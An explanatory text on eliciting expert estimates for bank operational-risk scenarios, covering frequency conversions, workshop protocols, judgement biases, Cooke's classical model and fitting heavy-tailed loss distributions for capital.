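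The probability fields are easy to misread. The instructions refer to the probability of the event "occurring", but in the PRA's worked examples the firm enters 0.98 for a 1-in-50 loss, which is the probability of *not* exceeding it. The entry is 0.98 in both formats, but for a severity it means that 98% of events cost no more than the stated amount, and for an annual loss it means that the year's loss is no more than that amount in 98% of years.

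The annual format can also miss very rare events. If a bank loses a data centre once in 50 years on average, just over 98% of years pass without such a loss, so the annual loss is zero at both levels in the PRA's example, 0.90 and 0.98. The bank would have to report amounts at higher levels, such as 0.99 and 0.999, or use the frequency format.

### Converting between events and years

Let $\lambda$ be the expected number of events a year and $s$ the share of events that cost more than some amount $x$. Losses above $x$ then happen at a rate of $\lambda s$ a year. The average gap between them, and the chance of at least one in a given year if events follow a Poisson process, are

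$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda s}, \qquad \Pr[\text{at least one}] = 1 - e^{-\lambda s}$$

If there are three events a year and one event in 50 exceeds a given loss, losses above that level occur at a rate of $3 \times 0.02 = 0.06$ a year, or about once in 17 years. The chance of at least one next year is 5.8%. An expert who took "1 in 50" to mean one year in 50 would be thinking of a loss only a third as frequent.

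To go the other way, Mentje and colleagues reason that $c$ years contain $c\lambda$ events on average, and that exactly one of these should exceed the 1-in-$c$-year loss $x_c$. Hence

$$x_c = F^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{c\lambda}\right)$$

where $F$ is the severity distribution. For $c = 50$ and $\lambda = 3$ this is the loss that one event in 150 exceeds. In the payment-outage example it is EUR 24 million, against EUR 10 million for the 1-in-50-event loss. If the bank entered the EUR 24 million on the form as the severity that one event in 50 exceeds, it would make such losses three times as frequent as its experts meant. If it entered the EUR 10 million as a 1-in-50-year annual loss, it would understate the risk by more than half.

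For events that happen less than once a year, the error goes in the other direction. If a bank loses a data centre once in 50 years on average, a loss size reached in one such event out of 50 occurs once in 2,500 years. The formula for $x_c$ also has no solution when $c\lambda$ is below 1, so this bank has no 1-in-20-year data-centre loss. An expert who gives a figure for one has misunderstood the question or disagrees about the frequency.

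An annual loss also differs from a single loss. Two outages of EUR 6 million each in the same year make an annual loss above EUR 10 million, although neither outage cost that much. The facilitator should therefore specify "one outage" or "all outages in a year" in every question.

### A session from briefing to record

In the Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009), 38 of 42 banks said they held workshops to gather scenario data, 29 interviewed experts individually and 8 sent out questionnaires. Many used more than one method. Kelliher and colleagues find workshops harder to arrange and manage, but value the exchange between experts.

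O'Hagan recommends inviting four to eight people, none of whom will naturally defer to another participant. In a bank, this often rules out a manager and a subordinate in the same session. O'Hagan suggests that high-ranking experts with very firm opinions submit those opinions in writing for the others to consider.

In the briefing, the experts first agree on a definition of the quantity. For the payment question, they have to decide how long a failure must last to count as an outage, and whether the cost includes compensation that the bank pays years later. They then practise on a trial question. In July 2014 O'Hagan ran a workshop for a British health planning project on how common long-term illnesses would be among people aged 85 and over in 2035. The five experts spent the morning on training, a practice exercise and the evidence, and started on this question at 14:15.

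Each expert then writes down an estimate without discussing it. O'Hagan first asks for the lowest and highest plausible values, then asks whether the expert would assume a report was wrong if it put the true value just outside that range. If not, the range is too narrow. The expert then gives the median, which the true value is equally likely to lie above or below, and the quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. In a scenario workshop, the quantity could be the average number of years between outages that cost more than EUR 10 million. The range then expresses how unsure the expert is about how often such outages occur, not how widely the losses vary.

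When everyone has finished, the facilitator displays all the answers together. The loss model needs the expected number of events a year, so whoever combines the answers should convert them into rates before averaging. Suppose that four experts have given median estimates of 10, 20, 25 and 100 years. The corresponding rates of 0.1, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01 average 0.05, or once in 20 years. Averaging the years directly would wrongly give about 39 years.

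The group discusses why the estimates differ. The expert who said 10 years may have been counting outages that cost EUR 10 million before the bank recovered part of the money, and the one who said 100 may know of a backup that the others had forgotten. The facilitator asks for reasons, preferably citing the evidence pack, and encourages quieter members to speak. O'Hagan warns against counting an argument twice because two people make it, and advises ending the discussion when it stops producing new ideas.

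The experts then revise their estimates privately or agree on a joint one, depending on the protocol. Kelliher and colleagues advise against settling the final cost figures on the spot. They would allow time afterwards for the finance department to help firm up the estimates, and for follow-up sessions if new questions arise.

The record should contain the first and final estimates, the reasons for any changes, and later adjustments. The standard templates that O'Hagan uses list the participants and their conflicts of interest, but leave out who said what so that people can speak freely. Even a careful record can omit some of the reasons. In the 2014 workshop, the group agreed on a probability of 0.2 for one outcome, although only one of the five experts had privately put it below 0.25. O'Hagan questioned this at the time and the experts explained their reasons, but nobody wrote them down.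 A reader would wonder whether the discussion had made the group overconfident.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Specialists in expert judgement have turned such sessions into fixed protocols. In the Delphi method the experts never meet. They answer in rounds, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers after each round, and may then revise their own. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which O'Hagan developed with Jeremy Oakley, brings them together for a discussion after their private estimates. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts make a private estimate, receive feedback, take part in a facilitated discussion, and then make a second, anonymous estimate, as Hemming describes in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*.

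| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first estimate | Experts work alone | Joint briefing, then private estimates | Experts work alone |
| After the first estimate | Experts see a summary but do not talk | Experts discuss the estimates, usually face to face | Experts see the estimates and discuss them |
| Final estimate | Private, after two or more rounds | Agreed by the group | Private, after one discussion |
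| Combination | Usually an average | None needed | An average, sometimes weighted |

The Delphi column describes the version that the European Food Safety Authority adapted for probabilities. In SHELF, the facilitator asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The experts' own opinions can still differ, but O'Hagan reports that they have always agreed on an answer to this question.

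The protocols differ on whether the experts should produce the final figure together. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, warn that seeking consensus can make the result look more certain than the individual experts are. O'Hagan objects that averaging produces a distribution that represents nobody's beliefs. O'Hagan has a stake as a developer of SHELF, but does not claim that it is more accurate, and notes that nobody has run the large experiment needed to settle the question. Soares and colleagues likewise find little or no empirical evidence for choosing between the methods.

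The choice between Delphi and SHELF is therefore a practical one. Delphi suits experts spread across many countries, or a bank where junior staff would not contradict their managers. Its weakness is that nobody can clear up a misunderstanding on the spot. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried its version, it emailed detailed instructions to the experts, whose answers showed that they had not read or had not understood them. SHELF depends heavily on the facilitator. SHELF's website suggests that an untrained person could run a competent session by following the documents carefully, but O'Hagan's article calls for an experienced facilitator.

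IDEA seems the best fit for most operational risk scenarios. Experts from different departments can pool what they know in the discussion, and the private second estimate makes it harder for a senior participant to impose a number.

### Checks to run in the room

Some errors are easiest to correct while the experts are still present. For example, the 1-in-50-year loss cannot be smaller than the 1-in-15-year loss, and outages costing more than EUR 10 million cannot be more frequent than those costing more than EUR 2 million. Restating an answer in another form also helps. If the experts have said that there are three outages a year and that one in 50 costs more than EUR 10 million, the facilitator can ask whether one such loss about every 17 years sounds right.

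Frequencies that look reasonable individually may be implausible in total. Suppose a bank has twelve scenarios, and its experts expect each to cause a loss above EUR 10 million once in 20 years. That makes 0.6 such losses a year, or 4.2 in seven years. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of no such loss in seven years is only 1.5%. If the bank has had none in the past seven years, either some of the frequencies are too high or several scenarios describe the same event, unless the bank has become much riskier.

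The experts should also compare their figures with known losses, without expecting a close match. Even if they get the 1-in-7-year loss right, the largest loss in a seven-year record will exceed it 63% of the time. A recorded loss above their 1-in-50-year figure is more worrying, because a seven-year record has only about a 13% chance of containing one if the figure is right. Kelliher and colleagues suggest comparing estimated fines with past fines, and assumed market movements with the bank's market risk models. *What insurers can learn from banks on scenario analysis* adds a comparison with the business unit's own risk assessment. Where that assessment covers part of the scenario, its estimate should normally be a lower bound. In the Basel Committee's survey, 26 of the 42 banks checked their scenarios against other data, but only three of the ten in North America did.

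Some firms also show the experts how much capital their estimates imply, to guard against absurdly large results. Kelliher and colleagues advise against this, because people may adjust their estimates until the capital figure looks comfortable. They would leave that check to the reviewers.

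## Why the estimates are subjective, and what reduces the error

The checks at the end of a session catch answers that contradict each other or the loss record, but an estimate can pass all of them and still be far too low. For fifty years, psychologists have studied how people misjudge frequencies and amounts, but mostly with students, and with events far more common than those in a capital model. Their experiments are a better guide to the direction of a bank's errors than to their size.

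### Where the errors come from

Most people have never seen the event they are asked about. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004), students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. One group read the odds. The other had to discover them by drawing outcomes from each option on a computer, as often as they liked, and typically stopped after about 15 draws in total. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled. Much of this difference arises because someone who spends seven draws on the gamble has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

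The participants were not experts and a 10% chance is not very rare, but the same arithmetic gives worse results in a bank. A manager who has spent a twenty-year career at one bank has a 67% chance of never having seen a 1-in-50-year loss there. Managers who haven't seen one will tend to estimate its frequency too low, and those who have may estimate it too high. Six such managers from the same bank share one twenty-year record. If they had worked at six different banks, their combined experience would cover 120 bank-years, with a 91% chance that at least one of them had seen such a loss. This is a good reason to invite people who have worked at other banks.

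Anchoring is the pull of a number that people see before they estimate. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) asked estate agents to value a house using information packs that differed only in the listing price. Agents who saw a listing price of $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. Each extra dollar on the listing therefore added about 41 cents to the valuation. The agents valued houses every week, so there is little reason to expect risk managers to resist anchoring better when they estimate a loss that none of them has seen. In a scenario workshop, the anchor is usually last year's figure, and the facilitator should keep it out of sight until everyone has written down an estimate. If the questions themselves contain amounts, half of the experts can work through them from smallest to largest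 and the other half from largest to smallest. The gap between the two groups' estimates shows how much the order matters.

People remember recent and vivid losses more easily than old ones, so they judge them to be more frequent (psychologists call this availability). *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) tracked flood insurance in communities across the United States. The number of policies jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily to its earlier level, although the risk had hardly changed. In communities that had not flooded but received the same television stations, the number rose by a third as much. Bank managers have more expertise than householders, but news about their competitors may affect their estimates in a similar way. A dated chart of losses over several decades helps them put last year's scandal in proportion.

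People underestimate causes that are missing from the list in front of them. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each caused. People who saw the full diagram assigned 8% to "all other problems". For another group, several major causes were removed from the diagram, so the share for "all other problems" should have risen to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A group that estimates the total cost of "system failures" from a list of five examples will probably leave out most of the cost of failures not on the list.

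People also give ranges that are too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa, in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), asked business students for ranges that were 98% likely to contain the true answer to a factual question. The answer fell outside 34% of the ranges instead of 2%. After the students saw their results, the figure was 19% on new questions. Another group gave 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles (Basel II uses the 99.9% level), and about 40% of the answers fell outside. The questions concerned ordinary quantities rather than rare events, so the errors came from overconfidence about knowledge.

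A heavy-tailed model greatly magnifies such an error. Suppose an expert gives EUR 1 million to EUR 100 million as the 98% range for the cost of an outage. With a lognormal distribution, the 99.9% quantile is then EUR 213 million. If the range really covers only 66% of outages, as the untrained students' ranges did, the quantile is EUR 17 billion. With the trained students' 81%, it is EUR 2.3 billion. A sensible committee would reject the largest figure for an outage at a medium-sized bank, but the example shows that the width of the range matters much more than its midpoint, and that training reduces the error without removing it.

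Training works better where feedback is frequent. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that three things made forecasts more accurate: probability training, working in teams, and grouping the first year's best forecasters into elite teams. Over three years of such tournaments, forecasters answered hundreds of questions that were settled within months, and they were overconfident by only about 3%. Someone who estimates 1-in-50-year losses gets no comparable feedback, which is one argument for practising on questions with known answers.

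In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Hofling and colleagues tested how far professionals defer to rank. An unfamiliar doctor telephoned 22 nurses on their wards and ordered them to give twice the maximum daily dose printed on a medicine box. Twenty-one went to give it before an observer stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and nurses who could talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 complied. The difference between the results supports the IDEA protocol's mix of open discussion and private estimates, although neither experiment involved estimating a probability.

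### When somebody wants a low figure

Participants may also have a reason to bias their estimates deliberately. A business unit benefits from a low estimate if it is charged for its capital or if its manager's bonus depends on the return on that capital, while a department that wants money for a second data centre benefits from a high one.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had one group of participants estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from others who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested $16.48 on average, and those who earned more when it was high suggested $20.16. When the estimators were told about this conflict of interest, the average suggestion rose to $24.16. Declaring the conflict made the advice worse, possibly because the advisers felt they had given fair warning. A form on which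 experts list their interests helps a reviewer, but it does not correct the estimates.

Evidence from real capital rules comes from lending. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks as they began using their own models to calculate capital for loans. The banks' estimates of default were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the default rates that followed. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans than on comparable ones outside the models, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. The study compared loan records and was not an experiment. Loan defaults are also common enough for a supervisor to discover the understatement within a few years, whereas an understated 1-in-1,000-year loss could go undetected throughout the careers of everyone involved.

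The obvious remedy is to have the unit's engineers explain how an outage unfolds, and to have people whose budgets do not depend on the answer make the estimate. However, these people usually know less about the risk.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, advise against correcting the bias by deliberately overestimating, which some people favour because underestimating a disaster is worse than overestimating it. They want forecasters to report what they believe and decision-makers to add caution afterwards. In a bank, the board would add a visible margin to the capital figure. If each expert added a private margin instead, nobody could tell how much of the total was prudence.

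### Cooke's classical model

A bank could also test its experts and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Calleo (2026) sets out the formulas in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

The analyst first collects seed questions, which are questions from the experts' field that the analyst knows the answers to and the experts do not. For payment outages, a seed question might be how many outages of more than an hour the country's ten largest banks reported last year. Each expert states 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed question and for every question the study is meant to answer. These quantiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall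 into the bins with probabilities $p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05)$.

The calibration score measures how well the actual shares match these probabilities. With $N$ seed questions, and $s_k$ the share of true answers in bin $k$, the analyst calculates

$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}, \qquad C = 1 - F_{\chi^2_3}(T)$$

where an empty bin adds nothing to the sum and $F_{\chi^2_3}$ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. $C$ is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss by at least this much through bad luck. It lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

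An expert could earn a good calibration score with very wide ranges, which would be of little use. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones. For each seed question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the share of this interval that bin $k$ takes up, the score for that question is

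$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

The information score $I$ is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole interval. The analyst averages it over all the seed questions. Each expert whose calibration score $C$ reaches a cut-off gets a weight proportional to $C \times I$, and the others get no weight. The analyst sets the cut-off so that the weighted combination, scored as if it were another expert, does best on the seed questions.

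Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. On the question about outages at the ten largest banks, Expert A gives quantiles of 10, 40 and 80, Expert B gives 70, 90 and 110, and the true answer is 52. The quantiles span 10 to 110, so the extended interval runs from 0 to 120. Expert A's bins take up 10, 30, 40 and 40 of these 120 units, which gives an information score of 0.28. Expert B's bins take up 70, 20, 20 and 10, which gives 0.75. For simplicity, assume that the other nine questions give the same information scores.

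| | Perfect calibration | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Between 5% and the median | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Between the median and 95% | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| $T$ | | 1.50 | 6.22 |
| Calibration score $C$ | | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score $I$ | | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| $C \times I$ | | 0.19 | 0.075 |
| Weight | | 72% | 28% |

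Expert B gave narrow ranges and missed four times out of ten, when one miss would be normal. The misses reduce Expert B's weight, but the narrow ranges partly offset this. A cut-off above 0.10 would exclude Expert B. Suppose Expert A estimates a 5% chance of an outage costing more than EUR 10 million next year, and Expert B estimates 1%. The weighted average is 3.9%, against 3% with equal weights.

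### Whether the weights help

Cooke and Goossens compared weighted and equal-weight combinations of experts in 45 studies, and the weighted combination scored higher in 44 of them, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). But they scored the combinations on the same seed questions that had determined the weights, and the score was the product of calibration and information, which the weights are designed to raise. A fair test has to use questions that weren't used to set the weights.

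Clemen made such a test in 2008 by leaving out seed questions one at a time and predicting them from the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least that well about one time in five. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. For each study, they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the combination on the remaining 20%, averaging over all the ways of splitting the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the methods were equally good.

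Cooke has an interest in the method, but this is respectable evidence that the weights improve the combined score. On the new questions, the weighted combinations were twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about 75% as high. They scored better overall because their distributions were narrower. That is an advantage in a forecast, but for someone setting capital for a 1-in-1,000-year loss, a range that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide.

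The scores are also noisy. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten seed questions cannot show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Because $C$ is a p-value, the scores of perfectly calibrated experts are also spread more or less evenly between 0 and 1. In the example, Expert A's calibration score is 6.7 times Expert B's, but two perfectly calibrated experts would differ by at least that factor about 15% of the time.

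Calleo studied seed questions that are related to each other, such as the same indicator in successive years. If something unexpected moves all of them together, every expert misses in the same direction several times, and the formula counts each miss as separate evidence. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when it used the usual score. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

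A bank would be especially exposed to this, because the easiest seed questions to write come from its own records. If the ten questions in the example gave only as much information as about six independent ones, Calleo's simplest correction would divide $T$ by 1.6. The calibration scores would become 0.82 and 0.27, the weights would become 53% and 47%, and the combined estimate would be 3.1%, almost the same as with equal weights.

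For most operational risk scenarios, equal weights look like the better default. Seed questions are still useful as practice and for showing experts how narrow their ranges are before they estimate anything important. An expert whose ranges miss the answer six times out of ten needs to know that, regardless of how the estimates are weighted.

### From seed questions to the tail

Seed questions test the 5% and 95% quantiles, whereas capital depends on the 99.9% quantile. Suppose an expert's 99.9% quantiles are so low that the true value exceeds them one time in 100 instead of one in 1,000. Ten seed questions would have a 10% chance of revealing at least one such miss, and a 95% chance would take 299 questions. So an expert may earn a high weight for judging ordinary quantities well, and that weight is then applied to their estimates of extreme quantiles, which nobody has tested.

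Defenders of performance weights can reply that skill lasts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, write that forecasters with a good record tend to keep it. Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students and found that the teachers had significantly better calibration and information scores on technical questions, so the scores do reflect expertise. Equal weights also rest on an untested assumption, that everybody is equally good at judging the tail.

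These replies support using a person's skill in a field to predict their skill on similar questions in that field. Evidence on longer periods and rarer events is mixed. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) compared specialists' and generalists' forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, of the risk of slow-moving political changes over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better on the spread of nuclear weapons but had no advantage on changes to national borders.

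The most direct test comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people, including experts on threats such as pandemics and nuclear war and "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record on short-term questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been resolved. Participants' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the long-term disasters were, so it doesn't help in choosing between people who disagree about the long-term questions. Short-term forecasting skill may still carry over to those questions, but nobody knows the right answers to them.

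The test is therefore more useful for excluding people than for ranking them. Someone whose 95% quantiles fail four times in ten is very unlikely to have accurate 99.9% quantiles, but someone whose 95% quantiles hold could still be wrong by a factor of ten at 99.9%.

### What tournaments found about very small probabilities

A forecasting tournament asks many people for the probabilities of near-term events and scores them once the outcomes are known. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Skill at forecasting rare events has little effect on this score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example of 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Someone who predicts all the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin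 flips scores about 0.125. Someone who has no insight into the rare events but lowers their average score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15 does better overall, with about 0.1.

The problem gets worse for rarer events. Most tournaments have used the Brier score, under which the penalty for calling a 0.1% risk 1% is, on average, less than a hundredth of the penalty for calling a 60% chance 50%. A good tournament record is therefore weak evidence of skill at estimating 1-in-1,000 risks. Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under this score, the average penalty for the tenfold error is about a third of the penalty for calling a 60% chance 50%. The penalty is infinite for anyone who declares an event impossible if it then happens.

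People can distinguish between small probabilities to some extent. In an analysis of 888,328 geopolitical forecasts, rounding them to a few broad categories made them less accurate. Jeffrey Friedman, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. A risk committee loses information when it replaces 2% and 0.5% with "unlikely".

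Karger and colleagues describe a long-known pattern in which people ignore tiny probabilities until a question draws attention to them, and then give them too much weight. This fits the experiments above, where students who only sampled outcomes neglected the rare loss. It also fits *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022), which reports that judges tend to overestimate rare events and underestimate very likely ones. Scenario analysis may produce both errors, with frequencies that are too high for events on the list and an implicit zero for everything else.

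Dividing a risk into parts also raises the estimated total. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students what share of deaths in the United States had natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. A bank that splits one scenario into three may see its capital rise although the risk has not changed, so it should also ask for the frequency of the whole scenario.

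The wording of the question can have a far larger effect. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would die out by 2100, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it showed the same people examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. The second survey changed both the scale and the examples, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The respondents also had no special knowledge, and few people have a settled opinion on this question. The size of the effect surprised the researchers, though one of the institute's employees expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters.

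An operational risk manager is unlikely to misjudge the frequency of payment outages by a factor of 750,000, because the evidence pack limits the plausible answers. For a loss that no bank has suffered, however, the estimate may depend largely on how the question is asked. A facilitator can ask for the same frequency as a percentage and, some time later, as a number of years, then show the group the difference. Examples should come from the same field and cover a wide range. A list of only 1-in-a-million events lowers the estimates, and a scale from 1% to 99% raises them.

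Karger and colleagues also suggest that forecasters could choose their own cut-off points, for example by naming the loss they think has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded. Forecasters could also break an event into a chain of conditions, so that they estimate several moderate probabilities instead of one tiny one. In the data-centre scenario, the chain might be a cooling failure, a backup that does not take over, and a restart that corrupts the data. The probability of each step must be conditional on the steps before it, because a summer heatwave makes several of them more likely. A third proposal is to practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. These proposals are sensible, but the paper is a research plan and does not test them.

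The same plan describes reciprocal scoring, a way to score answers that nobody can check. Two teams of good forecasters each try to predict the other team's median estimate. Each team learns within days how well it did, and if the teams cannot collude, the best strategy should be to work out what a careful group would conclude. A bank could do this with two groups of its own experts. The scoring would penalise a manager who shades a figure downwards, since the other group has no reason to do the same. It would not detect a mistake that both groups make, and shared mistakes are likely if everybody has read the same evidence pack.

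In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* described an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. These forecasts run for hours to years and repeat often enough for errors to show up, but a capital model lacks that repetition.

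### What "subjective" means here

The existential risk tournament shows how far apart informed people can remain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For nuclear war alone, the experts' figure was about seven times the superforecasters'. Participants had months to argue and a financial reward for persuading others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) report that neither side moved the other much. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no result would embarrass them soon.

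The resolved questions did not settle whether superforecasters or experts forecast better, because the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38. The experts did better on one of them, which asked whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. It happened in July 2025, which counts in the experts' favour by nearly four to one.

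An operational loss record is just as slow to show which estimate is right. Suppose that one group in a bank believes an outage costing more than EUR 50 million happens once in 20 years, and another says once in 200. Ten years without such a loss would be only 1.6 times as probable under the second estimate as under the first, and it would take 51 such years for the ratio to reach ten. A single loss of that size next year would be about ten times as probable under the first estimate, but the second group could still say that it was bad luck, and could be right.

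A scenario estimate is subjective in that two competent groups can read the same evidence, follow the same protocol, pass the same checks and still differ by a factor of ten. It isn't arbitrary, because people can show that an estimate leaves out a known loss, contradicts itself or comes from someone whose ranges usually miss the actual outcome. If the groups still disagree after this scrutiny, averaging their estimates before the committee meets hides the workshop's most important finding. The committee should see the capital figure under both estimates, and if both lead to the same decision, it does not need to know which is right.

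## Turning the answers into a loss distribution

A workshop gives the modeller two or three loss amounts for each scenario, each with a probability. Capital depends on the 1-in-1,000-year loss, which none of the experts has estimated. The modeller estimates it by choosing a probability distribution, fitting it to the experts' answers and reading off a point far beyond the largest of them.

### Three curves through the same two answers

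The PRA's reporting form gives an example scenario with a 1-in-10-year loss of GBP 20 million and a 1-in-50-year loss of GBP 80 million. The PRA supplies only these inputs. The fits below are illustrations and do not reproduce its own calculation.

In a Pareto distribution, the probability of exceeding an amount falls as a power of that amount. If $L$ is the annual loss in millions of pounds, the first answer gives

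$$\Pr[L > x] = 0.1\left(\frac{20}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

According to the second answer, this equals 0.02 at $x = 80$, so $4^{\alpha} = 5$ and $\alpha = \ln 5/\ln 4 \approx 1.16$. Each time the loss becomes four times as large, its probability falls to a fifth. Using this curve means assuming that the pattern never changes. Setting the probability to 0.001 gives $x = 20 \times 100^{1/\alpha}$, or GBP 1,056 million.

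With a lognormal distribution, the 90%, 98% and 99.9% quantiles of the logarithm of the loss lie 1.282, 2.054 and 3.090 standard deviations above its mean. The two answers therefore fix the standard deviation at

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 80 - \ln 20}{2.054 - 1.282} \approx 1.80$$

Going another 1.036 standard deviations beyond $\ln 80$ gives a 1-in-1,000-year loss of GBP 514 million, less than half the Pareto figure. Kelliher, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), who include some of the same British actuaries, suggest the Weibull distribution as a further alternative to the lognormal in a paper on validating models (*Operational Risk Working Party*). Its tail is thinner, with $\Pr[L > x] = e^{-(x/c)^k}$, and it gives a 1-in-1,000-year loss of GBP 354 million.

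The table shows the 1-in-1,000-year loss in millions of pounds for three versions of the second answer. The first answer stays at GBP 20 million.

| 1-in-50-year loss | Weibull | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 195 | 262 | 464 |
| 80 | 354 | 514 | 1,056 |
| 100 | 562 | 867 | 2,000 |

Lowering the second answer by a quarter, from 80 million to 60 million, cuts the lognormal result by about half and the Pareto result by 56%. Few experts could say with confidence whether a 1-in-50-year loss is nearer 60 million or 80 million.

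The experts cannot choose between the curves either, because the curves hardly differ in the range that people can discuss. The 1-in-25-year loss is GBP 44 million on the Pareto curve, 46 million on the lognormal and 48 million on the Weibull. Collecting more loss data will not settle the choice soon, because a loss above GBP 514 million happens only once in about 430 years if the Pareto is right and once in 1,000 years if the lognormal is. The gap is wider at the levels used for capital. According to Shevchenko and Peters, some banks set their internal capital at a level between 99.95% and 99.98%. At 99.98%, the Pareto gives GBP 4.2 billion and the lognormal GBP 1.2 billion.

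Raising the smaller answer can lower the capital figure. If the experts raise the 1-in-10-year loss from GBP 20 million to 30 million and leave the other answer at 80 million, the Pareto figure falls from 1,056 to 497 and the lognormal from 514 to 298. The two answers are now closer together, so the curve through them is steeper and the tail looks thinner. A business unit could therefore reduce its capital figure by raising its estimate of moderate losses. A reviewer should refit the curve after every change to either answer, and ask for a reason when a more pessimistic estimate produces less capital.

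### Three events a year

The PRA's second example uses the same amounts but applies them to single events. The bank expects three events a year, of which one in ten costs more than GBP 20 million and one in 50 more than GBP 80 million. The Pareto and lognormal curves keep the same parameters but now describe the cost of one event. The modeller has to combine them with the frequency to get the annual loss, using the Monte Carlo simulation outlined in the first section.

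Suppose the program uses the Pareto severities and a Poisson distribution for the number of events. It creates one year as follows:

1. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 for the frequency, say 0.52. With an average of three events, 42% of years have two events or fewer and 65% have three or fewer, so 0.52 means three events.
2. It draws one random number $u$ for each event, say 0.71, 0.34 and 0.05, and treats $u$ as the share of events that cost more than this one. The cost is $20\,(0.1/u)^{1/\alpha}$, which gives GBP 3.7, 7.0 and 36.3 million.
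3. It adds the three costs and stores the total, GBP 47.0 million.

After 100,000 such years, the program sorts the totals and takes the 100th largest as its estimate of the 99.9% quantile. On this curve every event costs at least GBP 2.75 million, which is too much for a trivial fault. Shevchenko describes the usual remedy, called splicing, which uses the recorded losses for the distribution below a threshold and a Pareto-type tail above it.

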